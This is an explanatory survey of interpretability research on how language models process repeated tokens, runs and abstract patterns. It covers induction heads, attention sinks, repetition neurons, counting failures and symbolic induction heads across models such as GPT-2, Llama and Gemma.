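In a trained language model, a repeated block also triggers heads that researchers know for other reasons. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 heads that help GPT-2 small choose the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to "Mary". Two of them, heads 5.5 and 6.9, attended from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", as an induction head would. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

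To check this, Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. Both heads ranked in the top five of 144 heads by induction score and in the top 20 by contribution to the correct next token.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit. On the repeated random tokens, most of them also raised the logit of the correct next token, as did most of the backup heads that take over when an ablation removes the name movers. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and two other heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are in the top 10% of heads for both attention to the right token and copying. All four are induction heads by the behavioural definition.

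Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect and lowered the logit of the correct next token on the repeated block. These negative name movers attend to names in the sentence and lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes incur a high loss.

In the sentence task, heads 5.5 and 6.9 also steer the name movers away from "John", a role that the random tokens do not reveal. Their output reaches the name movers through a group of intermediate heads and does not directly supply the answer, "Mary". To find out what information they pass on, Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads and the duplicate-token heads from other sentences. Changing the positions of the names had at least 88% of the effect of patching the intermediate heads themselves, while changing the names but keeping their positions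 had less than 8%. The later heads therefore seem to use the location of the first "John" and make little use of the copied token.

Some evidence indicates that these two induction heads use the two-head circuit. Wang and colleagues applied path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, and found two earlier heads, 4.11 and 2.2, that affected the answer through the induction heads' keys. These earlier heads also had the highest previous-token scores on random tokens. Patching the queries had no significant effect, so they saw no sign of pointer arithmetic. However, they ran this test only on the sentences about names, and for lack of time they did not confirm the mechanism in the weights.

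Head 0.10 attends to an earlier copy of the current token when that token is a name. It did not show up as a duplicate-token head on the repeated block of random tokens, although two other heads did.

### Tracing a small disturbance

All of these tests examine heads one at a time, which becomes laborious in models with many layers. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) instead tracks how a small change to one token affects the whole network. Luick gives the model a block of 64 random tokens twice, shrinks the embedding of one token by 5%, and measures how much the residual stream changes at every later position after each attention and MLP layer. He averages the results over all starting positions and 32 sequences.

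In the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the disturbance had a pronounced effect 63 positions later. The induction circuit explains this distance. When a 64-token block beginning A B repeats, the second A is at position 65, and the model uses the B at position 2 to predict the next token. Disturbing the first B should therefore affect position 65, 63 positions later. An effect 64 positions later would instead link the two copies of B, as a duplicate-token head does.

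Luick found that the effect in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B was largest at a distance of 64. The maximum moved to 63 between roughly the 15th and 20th of the model's 26 layers. GPT-2 XL showed a similar but smoother transition between about the 15th and 30th of its 48 layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the maximum moved back and forth several times in early layers before it settled at 63.

This is loosely consistent with what others have found about individual heads. Tom Lieberum, whose replication also appears with Olsson and colleagues' paper, found a clear induction head in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, in the middle of this range. In the larger models that Olsson and colleagues trained, however, most induction heads were in the first half of the network. The maximum in Luick's measurements may move only after the first induction heads appear, because their effect has to become stronger than the link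 between identical tokens.

The method also detects contributions that a search for heads would miss. Attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the effect at a distance of 63 in Gemma-2-2B, whereas the two-head account includes no MLP layers. The MLP layers may take part in the matching, or they may only amplify a difference that attention has already brought to the right position. The measurement does not separate these possibilities or identify individual heads. It also uses only random tokens and one block length, so on its own it can't exclude a rule based on distance.

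### Copying tokens and copying words

A random block contains almost nothing to copy except single tokens. In ordinary text, many words consist of several tokens, which a model could in principle copy as a unit. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that do this in Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia, four open-weight models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

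One experiment used a repeated block of random tokens, with the same multi-token name or word added to the end of each copy. For example, "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the second copy stops after "w". A corrupted version had different tokens throughout the first copy, so "waxwing" did not appear earlier in the input. The researchers then patched one head's output from the original into the corrupted version, at the last random token before "w", and measured the probability of "ax" one position later.

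At the patched position, the next token is "w", which is already in the prompt. A head that copies only the next token would carry information only about "w", so if the patch makes "ax" more likely after "w", the head must have carried information about more of the word. Feucht and colleagues call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

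The two rankings had little overlap, and the two kinds of head attended to different tokens. Before a repeated "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window", while concept heads attended to "ane", where earlier research suggests the model stores the meaning of the whole word. As a control, Feucht and colleagues checked whether heads also raise the probability of the second of several random tokens. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as big as those for real names, so concept heads do not simply copy any two tokens in a row.

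Ablation supported the division between token heads and concept heads. In Llama-2, removing the top token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and supply synonyms and antonyms. Removing the top concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could copy lists of English words after either ablation, presumably because both kinds of head can do this. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased whole sentences when asked to copy them. After the same ablation, Llama-3 wrote a shorter equivalent expression when asked to copy a Python loop.

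Another experiment suggests that concept heads carry meanings that don't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 concept heads while Llama-2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

The separation between token heads and concept heads isn't perfect. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2 also attends to the ends of words, and some concept heads attend moderately to the next token. The two ablations had less distinct effects for single-token words, and the ablation results for token heads in Pythia were less clear. Even so, the study shows that high scores on random tokens don't identify every head that copies. A head that copies whole words may score poorly because the block contains no words.

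### When the response appears in training

Induction heads form early and quite suddenly. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the induction scores of some heads rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. In-context learning improved over the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the training loss.

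The models' predictions changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys" in a phrase that had occurred before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences per update (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens per sequence (the context size, C). They took the first bend in the curve of the best induction score as the onset. The number of training tokens at that point was roughly

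N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives an onset after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences, it gives about 407 million tokens, but fewer than 800 updates. With larger batches, the onset therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The formula may not fit models with a different vocabulary size, which Aoyama and colleagues expect to affect the onset.

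Whether the heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads after a billion tokens when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. Short contexts contain few repeated pairs of tokens, so the researchers also varied the share of sequences with a repeated pair while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they formed. When only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Lieberum, however, found that models trained on an artificial dataset learned induction easily with a context of four tokens. This suggests that short contexts prevent induction in ordinary text mainly because they contain too little repetition.

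There is less evidence about when concept heads appear. In OLMo-2, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest ones had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so they may develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

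## Long runs of the same token or phrase

When the repeated block is a single token, the sequence is a run, such as "the" repeated 500 times. Runs are a poor test of which head does the copying, because at nearly every position the previous token, the earlier occurrence of the current token and the token that followed it are all "the". A previous-token head, a duplicate-token head and an induction head could therefore all support the same correct prediction. Researchers have learned more from runs about how a model recognises the start of its input and what it loses when every position holds the same token.

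### What the first attention layer computes

Suppose a prompt consists of k prefix tokens followed by n copies of a token a. In many current models, including the Llama family, position affects only the queries and keys. Every copy of a then has the same value vector, v, in the first attention layer. However a head divides its attention among the copies, it gets v back. If the prefix receives a share p of the attention at the last copy, and u is the weighted average of the prefix's value vectors, the head's result is

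p u + (1 − p) v

A single token a with nothing before it can attend only to itself, so its result is v. The two results differ by p(u − v), which approaches zero as p does.

With 5 prefix tokens, 500 copies and equal attention scores, p is 5/505, or about 1%. Equal scores are a convenient assumption, and a real head may prefer the prefix. If each prefix token scores δ higher than each copy, the share becomes

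p = k e^δ / (k e^δ + n)

With δ = 3, the prefix still receives 17% of the attention after 500 copies, and its share drops to 1% only after nearly 10,000. As copies are added, the share still falls towards zero as long as δ has an upper limit. The argument does not apply directly to GPT-2, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, which gives the copies different value vectors.

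Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. For one layer, the distance between the two attention results is at most 2rk e^δ / n, where r is the length of the longest value vector. They extend the convergence to any number of layers, but this part of the proof treats each new layer as if it attended only to the last position, although it also attends to the early copies, which the prefix still affects. The conclusion probably still holds, because those early copies make up a smaller share of the run as it grows.

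### Attention sinks

In most language models, attention usually defaults to the first token. This makes the first token an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content would justify. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues named the effect while trying to make models process long streams of text efficiently. They kept only a window of recent tokens in memory, which worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the window. The model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, then jumped by orders of magnitude. Permanently keeping the first four tokens in memory solved the problem.

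Researchers agree less about what the sink is for. Some see it as just a default position, and others as a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) links it to avoiding over-mixing, in which attention blends the positions together until the model can no longer distinguish them.

Yona and colleagues worked out how several open-weight models create the sink. Their most detailed evidence comes from Llama-2-7B. In its first attention layer, a token's query and key are nearly orthogonal, so heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gets back its own value vector, while later tokens get a mixture of other tokens' values. This difference is clear enough for a single neuron in the first MLP layer to separate first tokens from later ones perfectly. In the second layer,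 a few "sink neurons" respond to the difference and add a very large vector to the residual stream at the first position. Heads in later layers then attend heavily to that position.

This circuit detects a token that has received only its own value vector, rather than the first position itself. Late copies in a long run nearly meet that condition. The heads attend more strongly to tokens that differ from the current one, so the prefix tokens should delay the effect.

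Yona and colleagues recorded the output of Llama-2's first attention layer for a single token with no start token before it. They compared this with the output for a start token and a short prefix followed by 500 copies of the same token. For "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", the two outputs clearly grew closer as the copies accumulated. In the second layer, the norm (length) of the residual stream vector grew with the number of copies and approached that of the start token. In later layers, the copies of "the" attracted about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

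To find the neurons responsible, Yona and colleagues then zeroed the activations of those that wrote the largest vectors at the start token. Some of these ablations also sharply reduced the norms in long runs, and the researchers labelled those neurons sink neurons. The overlap is partly a result of the selection, since an effect on runs was one of the criteria. But the candidates were chosen using the start token alone, so finding any that controlled the response to runs is informative.

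| Model | Copies needed to form a sink | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 1, in the third layer |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 2, in the second layer |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2, in the second layer |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2, in the second layer |

Yona and colleagues tested Llama-2 on repetitions of each of the six tokens in "Another one bites the dust", and "Another", "bit" and "dust" produced no sinks. The theorem guarantees only that enough copies will come to resemble a lone token, and this may take more copies than the model can process. The researchers also found the behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama-2, so the other models may recognise the first token differently.

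A run with no prefix should behave differently, because all its copies give the same first-layer result from the start and none stands out as first. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports figures that fit this prediction. For a "uniform" pattern of length 16, apparently one token repeated, the first token of Llama-2-7B's input passed an attention threshold of 0.2 in 96% of cases but a threshold of 0.3 in only 0.01%. Evenly spread attention would also produce the 96% figure, because it gives the first token an average weight of 0.21 over 16 positions. With patterns labelled "distinct", the first token passed the 0.3 threshold in 83–90% of cases.

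### Why models fail to repeat a word

When a user asks a model to repeat one word indefinitely, some models comply for a while and then produce unrelated text. Each word the model outputs is added to its input, so the input comes to contain a long run of that word. Yona and colleagues argue that the first attention layer eventually treats the late copies like first tokens, which makes the sink neurons fire, and heads in later layers then give these copies the heavy attention that normally goes to the start of the sequence. The model then stops processing the sequence as a request followed by many copies of a word.

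The better evidence that the sink neurons cause the failure, and not just the large norms, comes from an edit to the model. Yona and colleagues overwrote a sink neuron's activation at every position after the first with its activation at the second token, where it is normally low. In their examples, the edited model no longer diverged, but they report no success rate. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points across three models, so the edit did little general damage. Yona and colleagues do not explain why some of the unrelated text comes from the training data.

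### Telling n copies from n + 1

A related result concerns how the end of a sequence changes when it gets one token longer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, take a sequence S followed by a token a, and compare it with the same sequence followed by two copies of a. Let h be the vector at the last position after the final layer. Their theorem states that for any ε > 0, however small,

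‖h(S a) − h(S a a)‖ < ε

once S is long enough. They call this representational collapse. S need not consist of copies of a, so the theorem covers more than runs.

The residual stream at the last position starts from the same embedding in both sequences, so only attention can make it differ between them. In a long sequence, one extra token barely changes the attention weights. In the earlier example with 5 prefix tokens and equal scores, adding a 51st copy lowers the prefix's share by 0.16 percentage points, and adding a 501st lowers it by 0.002 percentage points.

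The theorem assumes that the vectors are bounded and that position's influence on attention fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary position embeddings, which Llama and Gemma use, do not always satisfy the second condition. They found the same convergence with several position encodings in a simulated attention layer, but its queries and keys were random. They also show that convergence isn't guaranteed. If one set of attention scores alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and another 0, 1, 0, 1, the total difference between the resulting weights stays at about 0.92 however long the sequences are.

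Language models often store numbers at low precision, so rounding can erase a small difference between two vectors. Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B by asking how many 1s a sequence contained and comparing the final-layer vectors for a sequence of 1s with those for the same sequence plus an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference was near the limit of machine precision. When the sequences consisted of random digits ending in either one or two 1s, the vectors remained distinct at greater lengths, though the difference still tended to fall with length. In a separate task, copying a string of 1s, placing a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

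If n and n + 1 copies of a token produce the same final vector, a model asked to count them must give the same answer for both, and at least one answer is wrong. Barbero and colleagues tested counting in Gemini 1.5, a closed model whose internals they could not examine, and found that it quickly became inaccurate as the sequences grew. Its most common answer was 100, so it may have been estimating the length instead of counting. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in zero, it began to answer incorrectly at about 300 digits. Replacing the string of ones with alternating ones and zeros helped.

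Collapse probably does not explain most counting errors on short runs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes models that are asked to count ten repeated words and confidently give the same wrong answer every time. It argues that capable models more often fail to express a count than to represent it. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites several studies that recovered counts from inside models that failed to output them. In one of these studies, a late MLP layer overwrote the count. The paper also finds that model families give different wrong numbers for the same list, which is hard to attribute to a limit that all transformers share.

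Adding commas between the repeated words keeps Gemma's vectors distinct, as the collapse explanation predicts. But in some models, commas also correct miscounts of ten words, which *Repeated-Token Counting* attributes to a learned response to words separated only by spaces. The effect of commas therefore doesn't establish which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher needs to look for the count inside the model.

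### Repeated phrases and repetition neurons

Models also get stuck repeating whole phrases, especially under greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, used such loops to look for neurons that respond to repetition. Each model generated 1,000 texts in which the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. The researchers defined the onset of repetition as the point where the repeated text appears for the second time, and gave each neuron the score

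Δ = (mean activation in the 30 tokens from the onset) − (mean activation in the 30 tokens before it)

The models wrote these texts themselves, so they are not strictly probe inputs, but the comparison is similar. Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. The subtraction alone cannot show that a neuron responds to repetition, because the text after the repetition starts is also later in the sequence and easier to predict.

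Hiraoka and Inui therefore changed the activations during generation. Zeroing the top-scoring neurons from the onset reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, more than zeroing random neurons did. When they instead added 1 to the top-scoring neurons' activations in texts that had not been repetitive, more of those texts became repetitive. Raising the activations of random neurons also caused many loops, so some of this effect may come from disturbing the model in general. In one example, however, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context, rather than only making easily repeated words more likely.

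The last layer contained the most repetition neurons in all four models, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui compared these locations with those of induction heads in three of the models. In Gemma-2B, the neurons and the induction heads shared two peaks, but most induction heads were in layer 14 of 18 and most repetition neurons were in layer 18. Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no strong alignment, although some early peaks matched those of duplicate-token heads. Sharing a layer is weak evidence of a connection, since it does not show that the neurons use the heads' output.

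*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested both kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw ten labelled examples, then had to label a new sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it did not. The researchers removed either 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers or the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, and measured recall, the share of each class that the model labelled correctly. The table gives the changes in recall in percentage points.

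| Pattern | Pattern recall, neurons removed | Pattern recall, heads removed | Non-pattern recall, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters such as XHXH | −43.4 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| Letters such as VDDD | −55.9 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Letters such as XBVBX | −68.0 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −38.0 | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −59.3 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

Doan and colleagues summarise the losses in pattern recall as 40–68% from removing the neurons and 50–77% from removing the heads, although the lowest values in their results are 38% and 53%. Removing both groups together caused losses of more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Removing random neurons and heads had almost no effect on pattern recall.

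These figures overstate how much ability the model lost. When pattern recall falls and non-pattern recall rises, the model has partly switched to answering "Bar" regardless of the input. Removing the heads lowered average recall across the two classes by about 31 points for sequences like XHXH and 19 for sequences like XBVBX. These drops are still large, but much smaller than the drops of more than 75 points in pattern recall. Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after removing heads, so some of the loss may reflect general damage to the model.

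In the proposed cascade, induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons. The joint ablation doesn't clearly support this. If the neurons only passed on these heads' output, removing both should add little to the loss from removing the heads alone. The larger joint loss suggests that the neurons also receive useful information from elsewhere, perhaps from induction heads outside the top 3%.

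Removing 250 middle-layer neurons reduced repetition in generated text while lowering pattern recall with ten examples by at most 7 points. Removing the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40% but badly damaged classification and translation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) looks for a narrower fix by directly editing the weights of between 0.0007% and 0.085% of a model's MLP neurons.

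### Repetition early in training

A model can also start to repeat itself before it has learned much else. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks, including one in which the model receives 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. In correct answers, about 6% of outputs equal the next one. The untrained model also rarely repeated itself, but within about 50 training steps, about 80% of its outputs equalled the next one. The final-layer vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction).

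In another task, the model still went through a phase of using only a few different tokens even though no two neighbouring answers were ever equal, so this phase does not require adjacent repetitions in the training data. Repetition also seems easy to learn. When the task was to output the first number over and over, more than 90% of the model's outputs soon matched its first output, even when that first output was wrong.

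Slow learning of attention appears to prolong this early phase of repetition. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by ten from the start of training, the similarity between vectors at different positions peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Reducing those weights made the repetition last longer. They call this similarity "representation collapse" but distinguish it from Barbero and colleagues' theorem, which compares two sequences in a given model rather than different positions in one sequence early in training.

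Early checkpoints of larger models behave similarly. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity across eight generated tokens rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes an early form of repetition that works as a fallback without a dedicated circuit. An early checkpoint may therefore continue a run correctly before it has any mechanism for copying. This phase can be short. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to 0.43 by step 600.

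## Alternating sequences and abstract patterns

At least four simple rules give B as the next token in an alternating sequence such as A B A B A. An induction rule finds the most recent earlier A and copies the token that followed it. A fixed-lag rule copies the token two places before the position being predicted. A switch rule outputs whichever of the two tokens is not the current one, and a "least recently seen" rule outputs the token whose last appearance is furthest back. A correct answer rules out only a few alternatives, such as repeating the current token or choosing the most frequent one, which would both give A.

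A longer sequence doesn't help distinguish the four rules, because they give the same prediction for every token from the fourth onwards. Attention patterns are just as ambiguous, because an induction head and a previous-token head can attend to the same B. A component that is active at every second position may be responding only to the token B.

### Sequences that separate the rules

To tell the rules apart, a researcher needs sequences on which they disagree. The table shows what each rule predicts as the next token.

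| Rule | A B A B A | A A B A A | A B C A B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the last token, copy what followed it most recently | B | A | C |
| Match the last two tokens, copy what followed them | B | B | C |
| Copy the token two places before the gap | B | A | A |
| Switch to the other token | B | B | A or C |
| Choose the token seen least recently | B | B | C |

In A A B A A, the most recent earlier A is at position 4 and is followed by another A, so a head that matches one token predicts A. The fixed-lag rule also predicts A, while switching predicts B. But a head that matches two tokens finds the earlier A A and also predicts B, so a prediction of B is not evidence against induction in general. The prediction also depends on which matches the head uses. The last A has three earlier copies, followed by A, B and A, so a head that attended equally to all three followers would put two thirds of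 its weight on A and one third on B.

The sequence A B C A B separates the fixed-lag rule from the matching rules. It does not separate matching two tokens from "least recently seen", because those two rules make the same predictions in all three columns. The sequence A B A C A B separates them because matching two tokens predicts A, which followed the earlier A B, while "least recently seen" predicts C. Switching has no clear meaning with three tokens, and with two it is the same rule as "least recently seen".

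A trained model may also combine several rules. Its top prediction then shows only which combination was strongest, so the logits of all the candidates are more informative.

### Rules that fail on doubled letters

Models learn unexpected rules when these fit the training data. One researcher trained tiny attention-only transformers on 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block written four times. A one-layer model with smeared keys, the change that lets a single layer perform induction, reached an average loss of 1.24, and a two-layer model reached 1.40. Guessing evenly among 26 letters gives a loss of 3.26.

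When the block consisted of doubled letters, such as A A B B C C, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models. The researcher had found this weakness by analysing the weights. In both models, the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding lowered the logit of the current letter. In the one-layer model, two of the four heads also attended to the last few letters and lowered their logits. Lowering these logits added little to the training loss, because a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times, and only about one block in 17,576 consists of three doubled letters. On A B A B A, lowering the logit of the current letter would favour B even if the model did not look for an earlier A.

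The same two models also show that models with similar losses can follow different rules. The researcher gave them two different blocks in a row, such as X Y Z R S T A B C D E F, which never happened in training. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 when the first block then returned, but 6.42 when the second one did, so it confidently predicted the first. The one-layer model had losses of 0.99 and 0.73, so it slightly favored the more recent block. Models trained on ordinary text benefit less from learning such suppression, because excluding a few candidates helps much less with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens than with 26 letters.

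### Coin flips and separators

Large models have their own tendencies when only two symbols are available. In a later revision of their 2024 paper *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several chat models to produce 20 flips of a fair coin, so each model built up its own binary input. The alternation rate, the share of neighbouring flips that differ, averages 0.5 for a fair coin and about 0.6 for people trying to produce random flips.

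Llama 3 had an alternation rate of 0.649 when it put spaces between the flips, but only 0.382 when it wrote them as one string. Removing the spaces turned its preference for alternating into a preference for repeating, although the task was the same. The rate also dropped substantially in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. Components may therefore respond differently to "H T H T" and "HTHT".

Tokenization is one reason for caution. Each flip is a single token when the flips are separated by spaces, but without spaces "HT" can be a single token, so an alternating string may reach the model as a run of identical tokens. Llama 3.1 used tokens containing several flips in 24.6% of its output steps, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg blocked these tokens, Llama 3.1's alternation rate changed by only 0.015. Combined tokens therefore don't explain why its sequences look closer to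 random than Llama 3's, but the test does not explain why removing the separators lowers the rate.

The models alternated more often than expected by chance under all eight descriptions of the task, which included random walks and assigning patients to treatment groups. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because when the researchers gave five models the first 4 or 10 flips of a sequence, the continuations matched the original at only about half the positions, as expected by chance. But in all models except GPT-3.5, pairs such as HH and HT occurred about as often in the continuation as in the original. The researchers consider this consistent with a computation like an induction head's. They did not measure any heads, and a model that tracked only how often the flips alternate would behave the same way.

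They also trained classifiers on the residual streams of four open-weight models. The classifiers predicted the next flip almost perfectly from the first layer on, whereas multiplying the stream by the unembedding gave the right answer only in the last quarter of the layers. The models may compute the next flip early and convert it into a token late. But where a model's flips follow a rigid scheme, the previous flips largely determine the next one, so a classifier on an early layer may predict it from those flips even if the model has not yet computed it.

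In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-3.5 models, whose internals are closed, shift from random-looking output to repetition. They prompted the models with patterns such as 01 or 011 repeated many times, using "Heads" and "Tails" as the two symbols. With little context, the models continued with varied flips. With more, they changed sharply to repeating the pattern. Success on 011 is more informative than success on 01, because switching symbols every time, matching only the last token and copying from two tokens back all work on 01 but fail at some point in the 011 cycle. To continue 011, a model has to match at least two tokens, copy from three back, or do something equivalent.

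Bigelow and colleagues interpreted the sharp change as the model selecting one hypothesis about the sequence, reasoning that averaging over several would produce a gradual change. But averaging can also produce a change that looks sharp. Suppose a model averages over two hypotheses, a fixed pattern and a fair coin, and starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles those odds, so the pattern's probability rises from about 11% after 7 matching flips to 89% after 13.

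### Patterns filled with fresh tokens

With only two tokens, a model can succeed by keeping track of those tokens. To prevent this, researchers can define the pattern only by which positions match and use new tokens in every example. An ABA prompt might contain "cat dog cat", "oil pig oil" and then "sun hat", making the answer "sun". There is no earlier "hat" to match, and copying any token from the first two examples gives a wrong answer. The model has to use the examples to work out which query token to repeat. If the examples were "cat dog dog" and "oil pig pig", the answer would be "hat".

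Positional cues remain even when the tokens are new. The answer is always the first item of the query in ABA and the second in ABB, so "the token in role A" and "the first item" refer to the same token. Once a model has identified the rule, it can complete the query by copying the token two positions before the answer for ABA, or one position before it for ABB.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used such prompts to study Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model. With two complete examples, it answered 95% of prompts correctly. They propose that three kinds of attention head do the work in turn:

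- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, attend from the third item of each example to the earlier item that matches it. They write which role the third item plays, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third item of each example. They predict the role of the missing item.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the query item in that role and copy its token.

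The attention patterns largely matched this description, and the first two kinds of head attended more sharply to the second example than to the first. A separator follows each of the two query items, so the prompt ends with a separator. A standard induction head could match this separator to the most recent earlier one, which stands between the two query items. It would then copy the second item, which is right for ABB but wrong for ABA.

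Symbol abstraction heads and duplicate-token heads both attend to an earlier copy of the current token, so their attention alone would not distinguish them. The proposed difference is in their output. According to Yang and colleagues, the useful part of a symbol abstraction head's output describes the matching item's place in the example, not its identity. In GPT-2 small, later heads similarly used the position of the first "John" and made little use of the name.

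### Separating the rule from the token

When the two prompts in a patching experiment have different answers, a head that changes the answer may carry either the rule or the answer token itself. Yang and colleagues avoided this with a pair of prompts that follow different rules but have the same answer. With a single example for brevity, the pair might be:

- "cat dog cat, sun hat", which follows ABA and continues with "sun"
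- "dog cat cat, hat sun", which follows ABB and also continues with "sun"

The third item is "cat" in both prompts, but it plays role A in one and role B in the other. A researcher can patch a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the token, the model's answer should not change. If it carries the role, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and answer "hat", which is not the correct answer to either original prompt.

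To find heads that carry the token, Yang and colleagues kept the rule and swapped the query items, as in "cat dog cat, sun hat" and "cat dog cat, hat sun", where the answers are "sun" and "hat". A head that signals only "the item in role A" writes the same thing in both cases, while a head that writes the answer token writes different things. The score for both pairs is how much the patch raises the logit of the expected new answer relative to that of the original answer.

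Patching the role had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching the token had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The three-stage account predicts this order. Only a small share of the heads produced the effects.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result. Randomly chosen heads would have been a harder test, because the lowest-scoring heads are the ones least likely to matter.

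Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most alike when the role was the same, but also kept some information about the token. The researchers therefore describe the mechanism as an approximation of symbol processing.

Standard induction heads do not seem to explain the result. Across all heads, the induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the score for symbolic induction heads. However, most heads presumably score low on both measures, so a few could still score highly on both. A correlation therefore cannot establish that the two groups are disjoint, as Yang and colleagues describe them.

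Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with function-vector heads (correlation 0.82), which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Researchers identify function-vector heads by scrambling the examples, patching in a head's average output from intact prompts, and checking whether the correct answer becomes more likely. These experiments suggest that some function-vector heads work by induction over roles.

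### Classifiers tested on new words

Another way to look for a rule is to train a classifier on one set of words and test it on a set with no words in common, so that it cannot succeed by recognising particular words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using six patterns of equal length: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each prompt had two complete examples and the first three tokens of a third. They trained the classifier to identify the pattern from what each layer added to the residual stream at the last position.

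In Qwen3-8B, the classifiers transferred best in the middle layers. A classifier trained to name the last visible token did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues report similar patterns in four other open-weight models and conclude that the middle layers turn information about tokens into information about rules. This fits the location of symbolic induction heads in Llama-3-70B, although Zhang and colleagues did not look for those heads.

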